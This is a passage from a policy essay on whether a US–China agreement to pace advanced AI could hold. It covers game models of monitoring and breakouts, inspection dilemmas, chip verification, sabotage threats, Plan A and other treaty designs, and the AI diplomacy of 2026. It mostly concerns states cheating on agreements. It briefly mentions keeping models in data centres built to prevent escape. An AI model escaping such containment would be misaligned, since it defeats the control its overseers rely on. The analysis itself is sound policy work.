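In the game, discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32 per cent when *m* = 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. Both conditions hold when

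0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 1.5/27

Monitoring can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.9 months. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs each country 0.86. By month 18 the window is 7.1 months and the cost is 1.46, nearly the whole gain from pausing. By month 24 the cost is 1.80, and both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring, even though it could still deter a breakout.

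The last date at which the agreement can survive depends on the inputs:

| Case | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

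Matched safety research helps a deal hold, but the agreement must require China to match American research and verify that it does. Matching makes a mutual pause safer and so more valuable. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk under the pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Breaking out is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

The pause in this example is meant to last 36 months, so even the baseline agreement fails about halfway through. Some proposals need an agreement to hold for much longer. Plan A includes a five-year pause, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that could be needed for decades.

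In this game, monitoring can deter a breakout even when the breakout would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, an attempt would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, the chance of discovering a breakout in time would be only 49 per cent at the start of the pause. A 90 per cent chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. The deal therefore depends on each government making the same calculation as Gan, and a leader who was overconfident about evading inspectors might try a breakout anyway.

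### How the treatment of the gap affects stability

The baseline gives each country half of the strategic control, which is generous to a laggard. If the leader would instead get 55 per cent, both in a race and under the pause, cooperation lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. The laggard gains less from complying, so it is more tempted by an unanswered breakout. By Gan's formulas, the agreement cannot start if the leader's share exceeds about 62 per cent. Above two-thirds, the laggard would also rather wait than restart, so it could not deter a breakout by the leader.

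A deal that freezes a large American lead is therefore fragile even if Beijing signs it. Better terms for the laggard would make cooperation last longer. If the leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race but the deal divided control equally, cooperation would last until about month 17 instead of month 2.9, according to the same formulas. The leader would still gain from the deal, though by less.

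If the two countries have the same capability, a breakout immediately puts one ahead, and the other has time to respond only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that two countries equal in both capability and compute can cooperate until month 12.4 if a decisive breakout requires 12 months of full-speed progress, but cannot cooperate at all if six months is enough. A common ceiling could therefore remove China's reason for resentment but leave both countries less time to react.

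Gan's baseline also assumes that China always has 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If growing American compute shortens that time too, the agreement may fail at month 12.4 because China can no longer deter the United States.

### What the pause does to the risk

In Gan's simulations, racing at full speed carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both countries comply with a pause, the chance falls to 27 per cent for a 12-month pause, 7 per cent for 24 months and 2.3 per cent for 36 months. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 per cent, nearly as much as a mutual one. China's participation helps mainly by letting the United States pause for longer without falling behind.

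These figures assume that the danger ends for both countries once either completes its most advanced system, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If the other country keeps going and creates its own risks, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent with a 24-month mutual pause and 99 per cent with racing.

The simulated risks of a race are much higher than the 40 per cent in the game. At those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

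A deal can also fail when the race is less dangerous. In Gan's lower-risk case, racing carries a 28 per cent risk and the threat to resume it is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3. For a deal to hold, the race must be dangerous enough to justify inspections but safe enough that a country would still resume it.

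Gan acknowledges several other limits. The model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, that a government that breaks out cannot change its mind, and that the two sides do not renegotiate. A longer relationship could make cooperation easier, while ambiguous evidence could make it harder. Both sides racing also remains an equilibrium after they accept the agreement, so the result shows only that cooperation is possible.

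### When inspections reveal too much

The drawback of monitoring in Gan's game is that it uses resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the resources needed as negligible and examine what inspectors might learn. An inspection can show that a military base contains no banned weapons, but it can also show how to attack the base.

In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other monitors it. Leaving out discounting and the cost of arming, the first state complies if

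[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves, which the other state can use to reward compliance, and *G* is the advantage of being armed over being caught. A state that can arm faster has to be more open for the deal to hold. If *S* is 4 and *G* is 10, τ must be at least 17 per cent when λ is 10 per cent, and at least 64 per cent when λ is 30 per cent.

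A deal also has to be safe for the inspected state. Above some level of openness, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to prevent cheating is below this limit. Coe and Vaynman find that without the limit, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make monitoring as thorough as necessary.

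"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that inspections thorough enough to verify a deal can also threaten the inspected state's security. It finds this conflict in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might expose weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

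In some Cold War cases the conflict was less severe, and the superpowers accepted inspections. A limit is generally easier to verify by inspection when it covers large objects at a few sites, those objects differ from civilian ones, and the sites contain few other secrets.

### How far this applies to data centres

The buildings that house advanced AI meet some of these conditions. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares visible construction at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what the companies had announced. Countries can use satellites to check construction without anyone's consent, much as they once used them to count missiles.

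Satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are computing. The same chips can serve customers, run safety experiments or train a more capable model. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need access to records or hardware close to model weights, algorithms, customers' data and possibly military work. A limit on capability is therefore harder to check without exposing secrets than a limit on the number of chips, which is comparable to a limit on battleships.

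The two countries would fear different disclosures. American laboratories have more technical knowledge to lose. If inspections leaked enough of it to double the rate at which China learns from the American frontier, the simple formula for catch-up time would give 8.2 months instead of 12, shortening the response window the inspections were meant to protect. China's government is more secretive, and in Coe and Vaynman's theory the same inspection is riskier for a more secretive state. Friedman likewise doubts that Beijing could accept independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to the military.

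The financial cost of monitoring may be a smaller obstacle than Gan's baseline implies. In that baseline, monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain on the first day. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If that estimate is right, the deal could be affordable for much longer than 18.9 months, and the amount of monitoring each side accepted would depend on secrecy.

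### Verification technology in 2026

Researchers have designed ways to monitor AI, but governments do not yet have a complete system they could rely on. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists physical inspection, protection against indirect leaks of data, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Plan A assumes such systems will go from early prototypes to worldwide use in about three years.

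The Institute for Progress took a similar view of the work remaining. In August 2026 it recommended a government and industry consortium to build prototypes, shared hardware for testing them, and one data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. It also wanted American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without other countries' cooperation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that research is already under way, and calls for an independent team to attack the verification systems and publish its findings, including failures.

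Some designs would put the checks in the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares chips that only report their activity with chips that block prohibited work. Blocking prevents a government from suddenly abandoning the rules. But if one country secretly found a way around the restrictions, they would still bind its rival. With chips that only report, both countries could resume development quickly, so a cheater should gain less of a head start, according to the paper. By its calculation, an agreement holds as long as the first to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning the resulting race, if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 56 per cent.

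Research can also reduce how much sensitive information inspections expose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that near-term work could lower the costs and security concerns of verification. It also identifies severe political difficulties in regulating mobile AI devices such as weapons, so progress on data centres would not make every part of an agreement verifiable.

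### Resuming the race or cutting off trade

Detection deters only if a government acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019. A five-year delay would be far too long for an AI agreement with a response window of about seven months. But American AI companies would have commercial reasons to press for a quick restart, so Washington is less likely to hesitate than it was over the missile treaty.

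Trade measures would let a government punish a violation without immediately resuming dangerous development. Washington could stop selling chips, and Beijing could restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. By Gan's formulas, an additional 1-point penalty for a violator would extend cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 31. The penalty would have to be automatic or cheap to impose, since a government might hesitate to damage its own economy once the breakout had happened.

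Cutting off new chips would not quickly stop a breakout that used chips already installed. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the laggard's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time. Chip sanctions are therefore more useful as a penalty than as a defence. The penalty works only if the violator has something to lose, so Washington has a reason to relax some controls when the deal begins and keep the option of restoring them.

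### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a more forceful threat called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and that states should make it more predictable, for example by stating what they would attack and building data centres away from cities.

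Sabotage could work where the threat to restart fails, because a government that thinks a race would be disastrous has little reason to join one but a strong reason to stop its rival. The threat of sabotage might also protect a country too far behind to compete.

Its main weakness is that a state has to recognise a dangerous project in time. A state can see large data centres but may miss an important advance in algorithms, and it could mistake ordinary commercial training for a breakout. There is also no obvious point at which an attack would be justified. A state that guessed wrong might start a war over a project that posed no unusual threat.

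An attack might also only delay the target. The target could copy its models elsewhere, spread its computers over many sites or put them underground. If it had nuclear weapons, it could retaliate. A vulnerable data centre gives its owner a reason to act before the other side does, unlike a submarine that can survive a first strike and fire back. Friedman makes this point about Plan A, in which each country would put its data centres within the other's reach, and adds that a false alarm could cause them to be destroyed quickly.

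The risk of sabotage also makes inspections harder. Information about where a data centre gets its power and how it protects its network helps an inspector verify compliance, but it also helps a saboteur. A country that expected such attacks would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson examines the deal in Plan A. Under it, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. Davidson doubts that a country could detect a violation and destroy the violator's computers within days, before the violator copied its models or sent troops to protect the sites.

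Davidson is most worried that governments would not carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Plan A projects that in 2040 China will have about half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. Carrying out the threat would therefore worsen China's chances in the race that followed, so China would do it only if it feared an AI takeover more than an American victory. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the attack automatically, but this would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

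### How a pause can make collapse more dangerous

Davidson's broader objection is that countries would keep accumulating chips while they hold back their software. Plan A slows software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving their successors, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the extra chips. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could take less than a day.

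The agreement would also leave a stock of published algorithms that nobody was allowed to use. A violator could adopt them at once, and more companies and countries would have enough compute to do so. A government that feared somebody else was about to use them might then decide to do so first.

How much this worsens a collapse depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Davidson accepts that speed adds little risk if an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone. It adds much more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion and the risk was 10 per cent.

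Gan's simulations give some reason to be less pessimistic. Compute also grows in these simulations, but safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous at every level of capability. Under Gan's square-root rule, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would make research 100 times as fast, far less than Davidson's 600. The two analyses disagree about how much chips speed up research and how much safety work can offset that speedup.

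Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. This would preserve more of the response window, and governments could later build more chips if they found that safe. But software is easier to steal than data centres, and with more compute, developers may be able to build AI systems whose reasoning is easier for humans to follow. Limiting chips would also keep America's large advantage in compute, which is one of the terms Beijing has most reason to refuse. Plan A instead lets China nearly catch up in chips and algorithms, and Davidson fears this would leave China in a strong position if the deal failed.

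### The chance of collapse

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement in Plan A would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year, or 28 per cent over five years. Gan's shrinking response window suggests, however, that the risk could increase over time. The estimate is also a judgement about only one scenario.

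The AI Futures Project is more confident that secret projects would fail. A reader of its blog quotes its estimate that a covert project has less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The reader objects that China might still benefit from cheating if the agreement slowed the United States. A low chance of winning would not deter a government that wanted to slow its rival.

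A 48 per cent chance of collapse does not by itself make a deal worthless. In the earlier bargaining example, racing carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, a working deal carries 5 per cent and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Suppose that the deal has a 48 per cent chance of ending in a race, in which each side has the same chance of winning as before, and that the agreed shares apply only if the deal holds. The range of acceptable deals then depends on the danger of that later race:

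| Risk in a race after collapse | Overall risk if they sign | Leader's shares that suit both countries |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| 60% | 31% | None |

If a later race is as dangerous as one today, the range of divisions of control that both countries would accept is the same as for a deal that could not collapse, because a collapse only puts them back where they started. If safety research halves the risk of a later race, the range is wider, because even a failed deal leaves both countries better off than racing now. If accumulated chips double that risk, signing is slightly more dangerous than racing immediately, and no division of control would be acceptable to both.

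## Proposed deals tested against both refusals

A deal has to be acceptable to Washington, which refuses to give up its lead, and to Beijing, which refuses to accept that lead for good. It also has to last long enough to be worth signing. Existing proposals variously freeze the capability gap, close it, leave it alone and restrict one dangerous activity, or trade restraint for something else.

### A freeze or a fixed compute ratio

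Instead of freezing capability itself, the two governments could fix the ratio of their chips, which inspectors can count more easily.

The gap can still grow under a fixed ratio of chips if both countries keep developing AI. In the simple model of catching up, if both countries add chips in proportion until each does research twice as fast, the gap grows from 20 points to 40. The follower stays six months behind, because the leader now covers 40 points in that time. To keep the gap at 20 points, the agreement would also have to cap the total number of chips.

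Washington could easily accept a ratio, since compute is its largest advantage. The terms would be harsh for Beijing, because today's ratio would limit China to about 20 per cent of the American total. Japan's navy resented being limited to 60 per cent, and China would have to triple its compute to reach that level even if the United States added none.

The two governments could agree on a ratio of Chinese to American compute that rises over time, for example from 20 to 40 per cent over five years. Beijing would then be accepting a temporary inferiority. But under Gan's square-root rule, 40 per cent of American compute would let China do research at 63 per cent of American speed. In Gan's calculations, a laggard that strong could catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 to 7.6 months, so Washington would give up much of its response window.

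Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on chips, because they let a country do more with the same hardware. A country that found a better algorithm could gain on its rival without breaking the agreement.

### SALT I and limits on different things

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to unequal numbers by limiting only some of their weapons. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I. One was a treaty that set equal limits on missile defences. The other was a five-year interim agreement that allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 long-range missile launchers on land and at sea and the United States 1,710.

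The interim agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had about 450 and the Soviet Union about 150, or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had more than twice as many warheads because it had begun to fit several to a single missile and the Soviet Union had not. Soviet leaders could point to their larger number of launchers, and Nixon to the American lead in bombers and warheads.

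Congress approved the agreement by large majorities, but many senators disliked the lower American number. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, proposed an amendment asking the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35. In 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that each side could have a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

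The balance behind the original bargain did not last either. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads. Its missiles were often larger than American ones and could carry more, so the American advantage in warheads became less secure while the Soviet advantage in launchers remained.

A similar deal on AI might give the United States a higher limit on compute for training frontier models and China a higher limit on compute for running existing models in factories, hospitals and government offices. This would suit a Chinese government that cares more about applications than about AGI. Each government could tell its public that it had kept the more important advantage.

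The deal would be much harder to verify than SALT I, because the same chip can train a model or run one. Beijing would probably make the complaint that Jackson made in 1972, because it would have the lower number on the measure most people associate with the race. If China found a way to use its larger stock of ordinary chips for AI research, it could cancel the American advantage, as the Soviet Union did with its new missiles.

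### Plan A and a ceiling that both raise

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to the announcement, it is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments can order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. The governments then use sales records to trace existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

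After a temporary halt, training resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still develop and sell models, but they must publish their algorithms. They stop increasing capability in the mid-2030s, when the models are at about the level of the most gifted humans. Researchers then use these models to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, keeping them in data centres designed to prevent escape.

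Plan A would nearly close the gap in capability but leave a gap in compute. It projects that China will have about half as much compute as the United States in 2040. If future control were divided in proportion to compute, the United States would have about two-thirds. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning accepts a two-thirds share if it puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 21 per cent or more, and an equal split if it puts the risk at 41 per cent or more. Plan A is therefore easier for Washington to accept than an equal split, but a government that thinks the risk is 10 per cent would still refuse it.

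The scenario is weak evidence that Washington would sign. Astral Codex Ten explains that the AI Futures Project assumed a wise American government and required realistic behavior only from other countries. American AI companies would have reason to object because they would have to publish the algorithms that keep them ahead.

The project worked harder to show that China would agree, arguing that Beijing would share some of the fear of losing control of AI and would escape a race it was losing. Plan A also addresses the worry that a lead in AI would compound into a much larger economy. The two countries would allow AI-driven growth only in special economic zones that all parties could monitor. This would protect China from being outgrown but expose a large part of its economy to foreign inspectors.

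A country might secretly keep the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors failed to find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If China had a fifth as many chips as the United States and hid 1.5 per cent of them, the hidden chips would be 0.3 per cent of the American total. Gan's square-root rule suggests they could support research at only about 5 per cent of the American speed.

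A much more efficient algorithm would undermine this calculation. In the comments on the announcement, one reader argues that researchers could find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and that Plan A should therefore stop them from sharing new ideas. Another replies that secrecy would not make the deal stable, because if Chinese and American officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about the discovery and each could use it in secret.

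The ceiling rises partly because the AI Futures Project does not expect the deal to last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so training a dangerous system might eventually take no more hardware than a university owns, and inspectors could then no longer find every project by looking for large data centres.

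Plan A also relies on placing each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them, but Tom Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. One participant in the discussion prefers to restrict the supply of compute tightly and let algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. This version would preserve more of the American advantage in chips, which would make it easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

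### A halt to work on superintelligence

The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence goes further than Plan A. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Companies use far more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today's best models. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. Countries would have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

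The drafters concede that the United States would give up its lead. People could keep using existing systems, so American models might remain better for some time. But American companies could no longer build the next generation with their larger supply of chips, which is the main reason to expect the lead to grow.

A halt would be safer than a deal that left some risk of catastrophe, but the extra safety would do little to persuade the leader to accept an equal split. If a halt removed all the risk, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept an equal split when the race carried at least a 37.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the deal still carried a 5 per cent risk, the risk in the race would have to be at least 41 per cent. The leader's decision depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

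China would have less to lose, because its plan to spread AI through the economy relies on applications, many of which it could develop from existing models. A halt would also prevent the United States from reaching superintelligence first. But the treaty would give inspectors access to much smaller groups of chips than Plan A's large data centres, which might be a serious obstacle in a country as secretive as China.

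A halt might have to last for decades. It would also be easier to break out of than a freeze at the present frontier, because existing data centres could train models far above the limit without new hardware. Expelling the inspectors would be a clear warning, but the other country might have little time to respond.

### A joint project

The two countries could also jointly own a single laboratory with the sole right to develop frontier AI. The capability gap would disappear because they would no longer develop frontier systems separately. Ownership and voting rights could still be unequal. For instance, the laboratory's charter could give the leader 72 per cent of future control, the share it received under the Nash bargaining solution in the earlier example.

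When the satellite consortium Intelsat began in 1964, the United States held a 61 per cent share. Later rules linked each member's share to how much it used the system. But the Soviet Union stayed out, and in 1971 it and its allies founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik. Beijing might likewise prefer to develop its own AI rather than join a project that Washington controlled.

Washington's main objection would be that after a few years in the laboratory, Chinese engineers would know most of what the Americans knew, and would keep that knowledge if the project broke up. Whichever country hosted the laboratory could also seize the building, the chips and the most capable system in the world. A site in a third country would reduce this second danger, but only if neither side could get troops there much faster than the other.

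A joint project is therefore the best design for dealing with an indivisible prize, but one of the worst for dealing with a commitment problem. It would need more trust at the start than the other designs, although a smaller joint laboratory working only on safety could begin without frontier models.

### A limit on automated AI research

A narrower deal would limit the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. Companies could still compete to improve their models with human researchers, and to sell and deploy those models.

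If the limit halved both countries' progress in the earlier example, two years of development would take the United States from 100 to 130 and China from 80 to 100. The US lead would grow from 20 points to 30, compared with 40 in an unrestricted race. Washington could accept this without giving up its lead. Beijing would be closer to the frontier than if both had raced, and the United States would be less likely to turn a few months' advantage into a decisive one.

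Amodei, Gao Wen and the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 have all proposed limits of this kind, and none of their proposals requires the parties to agree on who should be ahead.

The limit would also reduce the chance of a sudden jump in power, which in Powell's analysis can cause bargaining to fail. The leader would therefore risk less by letting its rival gain in other areas.

The obstacle is verification. Inspectors would need to know whether people or AI systems choose the experiments in a company's research department, which is some of the most sensitive information the company has. No clear boundary separates an AI agent that corrects a researcher's code from one that plans the next model. A limit on the compute used for research experiments would be easier to check, but it would also slow down human researchers. Each country would be tempted to violate the deal secretly, since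 even a short period of automated research might give it a large head start.

### Chips, access or later income in return for restraint

Washington could leave the gap roughly as it is and offer Beijing something in return for accepting it. Chips are the most obvious offer, but recent American policy makes them a poor one. In November 2026 Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that it had drawn few Chinese orders because China was trying to develop its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

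Beijing therefore seems to have little interest in the chip that Washington is willing to sell. Rented compute would probably be worth more to Chinese companies, which have relied on it to train frontier models. It would also be safer for the United States to offer, because Washington could cut off access on the day it discovered a breakout but could not recover chips already installed in China.

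Beijing would see the same feature as a weakness, because the United States could cut off access over a dispute about trade or Taiwan. China could protect itself by delivering its side of the deal in stages, for example by promising to supply rare earths only as long as the access lasts, so that each country would have something to withhold.

The governments have a forum where they could make such a trade. They held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But chip export controls were kept off the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Washington therefore could not offer its most valuable concession in those talks.

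A promise to share the income from advanced AI has a worse timing problem, because the leader would have to pay once it was much stronger and no longer needed the laggard's restraint. Plan A offers countries other than the two main parties access to AI, a share of the wealth and data centres on their territory. Data centres are the most credible of these, because the leader has to build them early and the host can keep them if the leader stops paying. But they would also help the host catch up, which would shrink the lead that the leader wanted to protect.

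### Small reciprocal steps

Governments can sometimes exchange restraint without first negotiating a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges. The circumstances were unusually favourable because the Cold War was ending and both governments feared losing control of weapons they no longer needed.

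For AI, the countries could take turns pausing. Suppose all American companies stopped frontier development for six weeks, about as long as Anthropic delayed its next model. In the simple model, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.5. If China then stopped for six weeks while the United States resumed, the gap would return to about 20. If they kept alternating, each country would advance at half its normal speed, and the gap would end every cycle about where it began.

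If China did not take its turn, the United States would have lost 4.5 points. Most of this loss would be temporary, because a laggard learns less from a leader that is only slightly ahead. After a year of racing, the gap would be back to 19 points. A six-month American pause would be much riskier, since it would reduce the gap to about 6 points before Washington learned whether China would respond.

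If the two countries took turns pausing, neither government would have to sign a statement about who stays ahead, so the deal avoids the issue that makes both refuse. The United States would keep most of its lead throughout, and China would accept no permanent limit. But each country would need to see that the other had stopped. The method also gains time slowly, since a year of alternating six-week pauses would advance the frontier six months less than usual. A single missed turn could end the exchange.

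Building verification tools together would be an even safer first step, because neither country would have to slow down to do it. The computer scientists who wanted Washington to support work on tools for pacing AI development were asking for this kind of preparation.

### What the two governments have agreed

The agreements of 2026 are smaller than any of these designs. At a May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also planned a Board of Trade to negotiate over less sensitive goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets the board as a way to bargain over farm products, energy and consumer goods while leaving out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

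Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. When it ended, both governments announced the incident channel and the November round of the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

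*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) did not use it. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that technical definitions could be hard to agree on.

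The incident channel addresses false alarms. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. A pacing agreement would need such a channel too, because either side might mistake an accident for a breakout. Neither government has said who will run the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) relays Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack.

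The dialogue could reduce disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In a speech on 10 November, covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said it would include human oversight and testing before release. China's public summary did not mention either topic. Kyle Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. If both countries ran the same tests and got similar results, their estimates of the risk might converge, which would make a deal easier.

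By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the next round. It is unclear whether the dialogue produced anything apart from what Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen two days later. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This is broader than Xi's November 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

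The Shenzhen understanding addresses the fear that a machine could start or escalate a war. Compliance would be very difficult to verify, because a government cannot see whether a person or a computer made a decision inside another country's command system. Still, both governments have their own reasons to keep control of their armed forces, so they might comply without inspections.

None of these steps affects the lead. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). The two presidents are due to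 meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but not the gap between the United States and China.

### The designs compared

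| Design | What happens to the gap | Why the leader might sign | Why the laggard might sign | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gap | Stays at 20 points | It keeps its lead | It expects to fall further behind in a race | Growing compute shortens the response window; the laggard comes to resent the terms |
| Fixed compute ratio | Doubles if both do research twice as fast, unless total compute is capped | It keeps its largest advantage | The ratio could rise on a schedule | Better algorithms make chips a poor measure |
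| Unequal limits on different things | The leader stays ahead at the frontier, and the laggard gains in deployment | It keeps the advantage it values most | It gets a higher limit where its own priorities lie | The same chips serve both purposes; one side catches up in the other's category |
| Plan A | Nearly closes in capability, while a compute gap remains | It thinks a race is very dangerous | It gets published algorithms and escapes a race it is losing | Secret use of a better algorithm; threats that nobody carries out |
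| Halt to superintelligence work | The leader can no longer extend its lead | It thinks a race is more dangerous still | Its rival cannot reach superintelligence first, and it can keep applying existing models | It must last for decades, and existing chips allow a fast breakout |
| Joint project | Disappears at the frontier | It can hold the larger share | It gets a share of the best systems | The host seizes the project, or the laggard leaves with the knowledge |
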